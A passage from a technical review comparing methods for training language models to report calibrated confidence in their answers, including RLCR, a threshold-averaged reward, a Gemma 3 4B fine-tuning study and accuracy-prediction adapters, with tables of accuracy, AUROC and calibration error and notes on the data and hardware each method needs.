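| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
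|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage in finding errors on HotpotQA is less clear, because token probability ranked the answers slightly better without any confidence training. RLCR's Brier score there was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other tasks, where its AUROC was well above those of the alternatives, although its calibration error of 0.21 is still high.

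On maths problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward. A separate classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it was a second 7-billion-parameter model that would need its own memory.

Calibration also varied by model. With OLMo-2-7B, the HotpotQA calibration error was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after training on correctness alone. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.58 for both models.

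RLCR also makes responses longer, because the model analyses its uncertainty before stating a number. Responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after training on correctness alone. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09, which may be acceptable on a busy server.

### Averaging over levels of risk

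In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same reward from a different starting point. They wanted a model that answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t chosen by the user. At first they put the threshold in the prompt and penalised wrong answers more heavily when the threshold was high. This failed because the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when guessing carried no penalty.

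They then had the model always answer and state a confidence, and a program withheld the answer if the confidence was below a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one 2t − 1. The training reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0.8, the program shows the answer for 80% of thresholds and withholds it for the other 20%, and withheld answers score 0.8 on average. A right answer gets a reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the same as in RLCR, and a wrong one gets −0.64.

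The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. They used a version of ECE that needs no bins:

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, BeyondAIME | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Correctness reward, BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
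| Calibrated reward, BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| Original, SimpleQA | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Calibrated reward, SimpleQA | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |

On the maths problems, the small model's confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than GPT-5's (AUROC 0.706), though GPT-5 solved far more of the problems (68%).

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The higher AUROC on SimpleQA supports this for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. But the model's stated confidence averaged roughly 50%, while only about 6% of its answers were right. An organisation that used these probabilities on factual questions would have to correct them.

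### The Gemma 3 4B experiment

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried supervised fine-tuning on a single consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory. The study was pre-registered, meaning that Cacioli filed the method and the criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data. The plan was as follows:

1. Gemma 3 4B answers 2,000 trivia questions ten times each.
2. The number of right answers sets the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.
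3. The training set keeps only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model doesn't learn wrong answers.
4. A control model trains on the same answers with the targets shuffled.
5. Both models answer 1,000 new trivia questions.

The study calls the targets "self-consistency", but they count right answers instead of matching ones, so they require reference answers.

The planned version lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the criteria for stopping the project. The filter in the third step caused this. Gemma had answered 963 of the questions correctly all ten times and 729 of them not once, with few in between. The filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time.

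Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while the shuffled control stayed at 0.501. The model now wrote either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. It was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, so the numbers helped separate right answers from wrong ones but were too extreme to be accurate probabilities.

This repair is weaker evidence than a planned success would have been, because it came after the planned test had failed, and changing a method until it works can produce a lucky result. But the reason for the failure is simple, and the repair follows directly from it. The gain is also large, and the control shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it. The experiment therefore gives good reason to include questions the model gets wrong in confidence training. It gives much weaker evidence about the size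 of the benefit elsewhere, because it used one model and one training run. The reported gain of 0.168 also doesn't match the 0.220 difference between the two published AUROCs.

Accuracy on MMLU, which wasn't part of the training, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this result deserves even less weight. For comparison, the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 62% in Knoop and Holtmann's tests. Cacioli had to use a different parser for each model's answers, and only 66 of the control's 498 replies were readable, so the increase may largely reflect the format of the answers.

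The repaired model also lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia. Learning from wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy had fallen just as much with the filter in place. Both versions were trained to write an answer as well as a confidence. Jang and colleagues trained only the confidence tokens and accuracy did not fall, so their design is safer.

### What the training teaches

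*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* suggests that a model learns two different things when trained to predict its own accuracy. The researchers trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about general academic subjects, medicine or arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, using a LoRA adapter and a probe. The test questions came from categories left out of training, such as ophthalmology.

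For each question, the researchers compared the prediction with accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right option, and with concentration, how strongly the model favoured any one option. They calculated concentration in the same way as Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence, but over the answer options, so it is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all the options share it equally.

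Accuracy and concentration can differ widely. If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its concentration is 0.88.

On questions very similar to the training data, predictions followed accuracy. After training on arithmetic that included easy addition and medium multiplication, Qwen3.5-9B made predictions for a new category, easy multiplication, that had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On unfamiliar medical topics, predictions followed concentration more closely, with correlations of 0.94 for concentration and 0.81 for accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it consistently chose a wrong option on many of these medical questions.

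The pattern held when the researchers tested models on entirely different subjects. After training on arithmetic, the models' predictions matched accuracy on arithmetic questions but concentration on medical ones. Across about 38,600 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the predictions matched concentration.

This limits what training can do about confident errors, such as the outdated procurement threshold described earlier. The model strongly favours the old figure, so after confidence training on trivia it would probably state a high probability of being right. As with probes, labelled questions on procurement could help, but only on that subject and similar ones.

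Training on public datasets may have limited value if the trained model's answers on unfamiliar subjects reflect little more than how concentrated its token probabilities are. A program can already calculate that concentration from the token probabilities, which would be simpler than training the model to report it.

The doubt is weaker for models that reason before answering. Such a model often settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. RLCR did rank answers better than token probability on unfamiliar tasks. The ten models answered without reasoning and made their predictions before answering, so they had no work to check for mistakes.

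### Effects on accuracy and other abilities

Training for calibration sometimes lowers accuracy, though it doesn't have to. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that, in overconfident models, the parameter changes that improve accuracy tend to conflict with those that reduce calibration error, so it trains accuracy and calibration separately. This conflict doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, because the proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, not whether training will reach it.

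Training can also harm abilities outside the training task. Damani and colleagues tried a short supervised stage before RLCR, using 500 maths solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on tasks other than maths was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after training on correctness alone. On these tasks, the model often found the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, an error that a test on maths alone would have missed. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

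A supervised stage isn't always harmful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a supervised first stage aimed at confidence improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods without lowering accuracy. The models also stated the same few high numbers less often.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two tokens for confidence and reads it from their relative probability, instead of having the model write a number. Training can then adjust that probability directly rather than relying on a reward for whichever number the model wrote. Both accuracy and calibration improved in the study's tests.

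The surest way to protect the answers is to leave the answering model unchanged. The adapters in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* can only predict accuracy, so the original model has to write the answers with the adapter switched off. The server must then process the prompt again with the adapter on, which makes the check slower on long documents, because the adapter changes the intermediate results that the server would otherwise reuse.

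### What a local team needs

The methods differ greatly in how much data and computing they use:

| Training | Questions with known answers | Answers generated | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, supervised | 2,000 | 20,000 | One 16 GB consumer GPU |
| Ten models predicting their accuracy | About 10,000 to 109,000 per dataset | None | One 80 GB H100 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 20,000 | 640,000 | A100 or H100 data-centre GPUs |

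A team with one consumer GPU and a few hundred checked answers can fit a correction, but it has too few labels for any of these experiments. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trained LoRA adapters with 5,000 examples, 1,000 from each of five datasets. The team can add public questions to reach a similar number, but the model may then learn little about the team's own subject.

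Grading is often a bigger obstacle than the number of questions. A program can check a short factual answer or a sum against a reference, but not a contract summary, and 640,000 summaries are too many for people to read. If privacy rules out a cloud model as the grader, a local model has to grade them. *LoVeC* (2025), which covers a method for training confidence in long responses, found that Llama 3 8B did slightly worse when it labelled its own training data than when GPT-4o labelled it, but still beat strong alternatives. However, a model that labels its own answers may mark its confident errors as correct.

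The team also has to repeat this work after every model upgrade, because an adapter fits one version of one model and the sampled accuracies describe only that version. Each time, the team has to generate and grade new answers, train again, and retest every task the model performs. Refitting a correction also needs newly graded answers, but the fitting takes seconds and can't damage the model.

A team with a few thousand labels can train a probe instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the Gemma experiment, a probe trained on the same 2,000 questions had an AUROC of 0.805 on the original model's answers, compared with 0.774 for the retrained model's stated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage on trivia, where Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.116 with a probe and 0.246 with stated confidence. But on GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b's stated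 confidence beat the probe (0.025 against 0.029). Retraining makes most sense when the probability has to appear in the text, for example because the application can't read activations, or when the team is already fine-tuning the model for its own task and has labelled answers.
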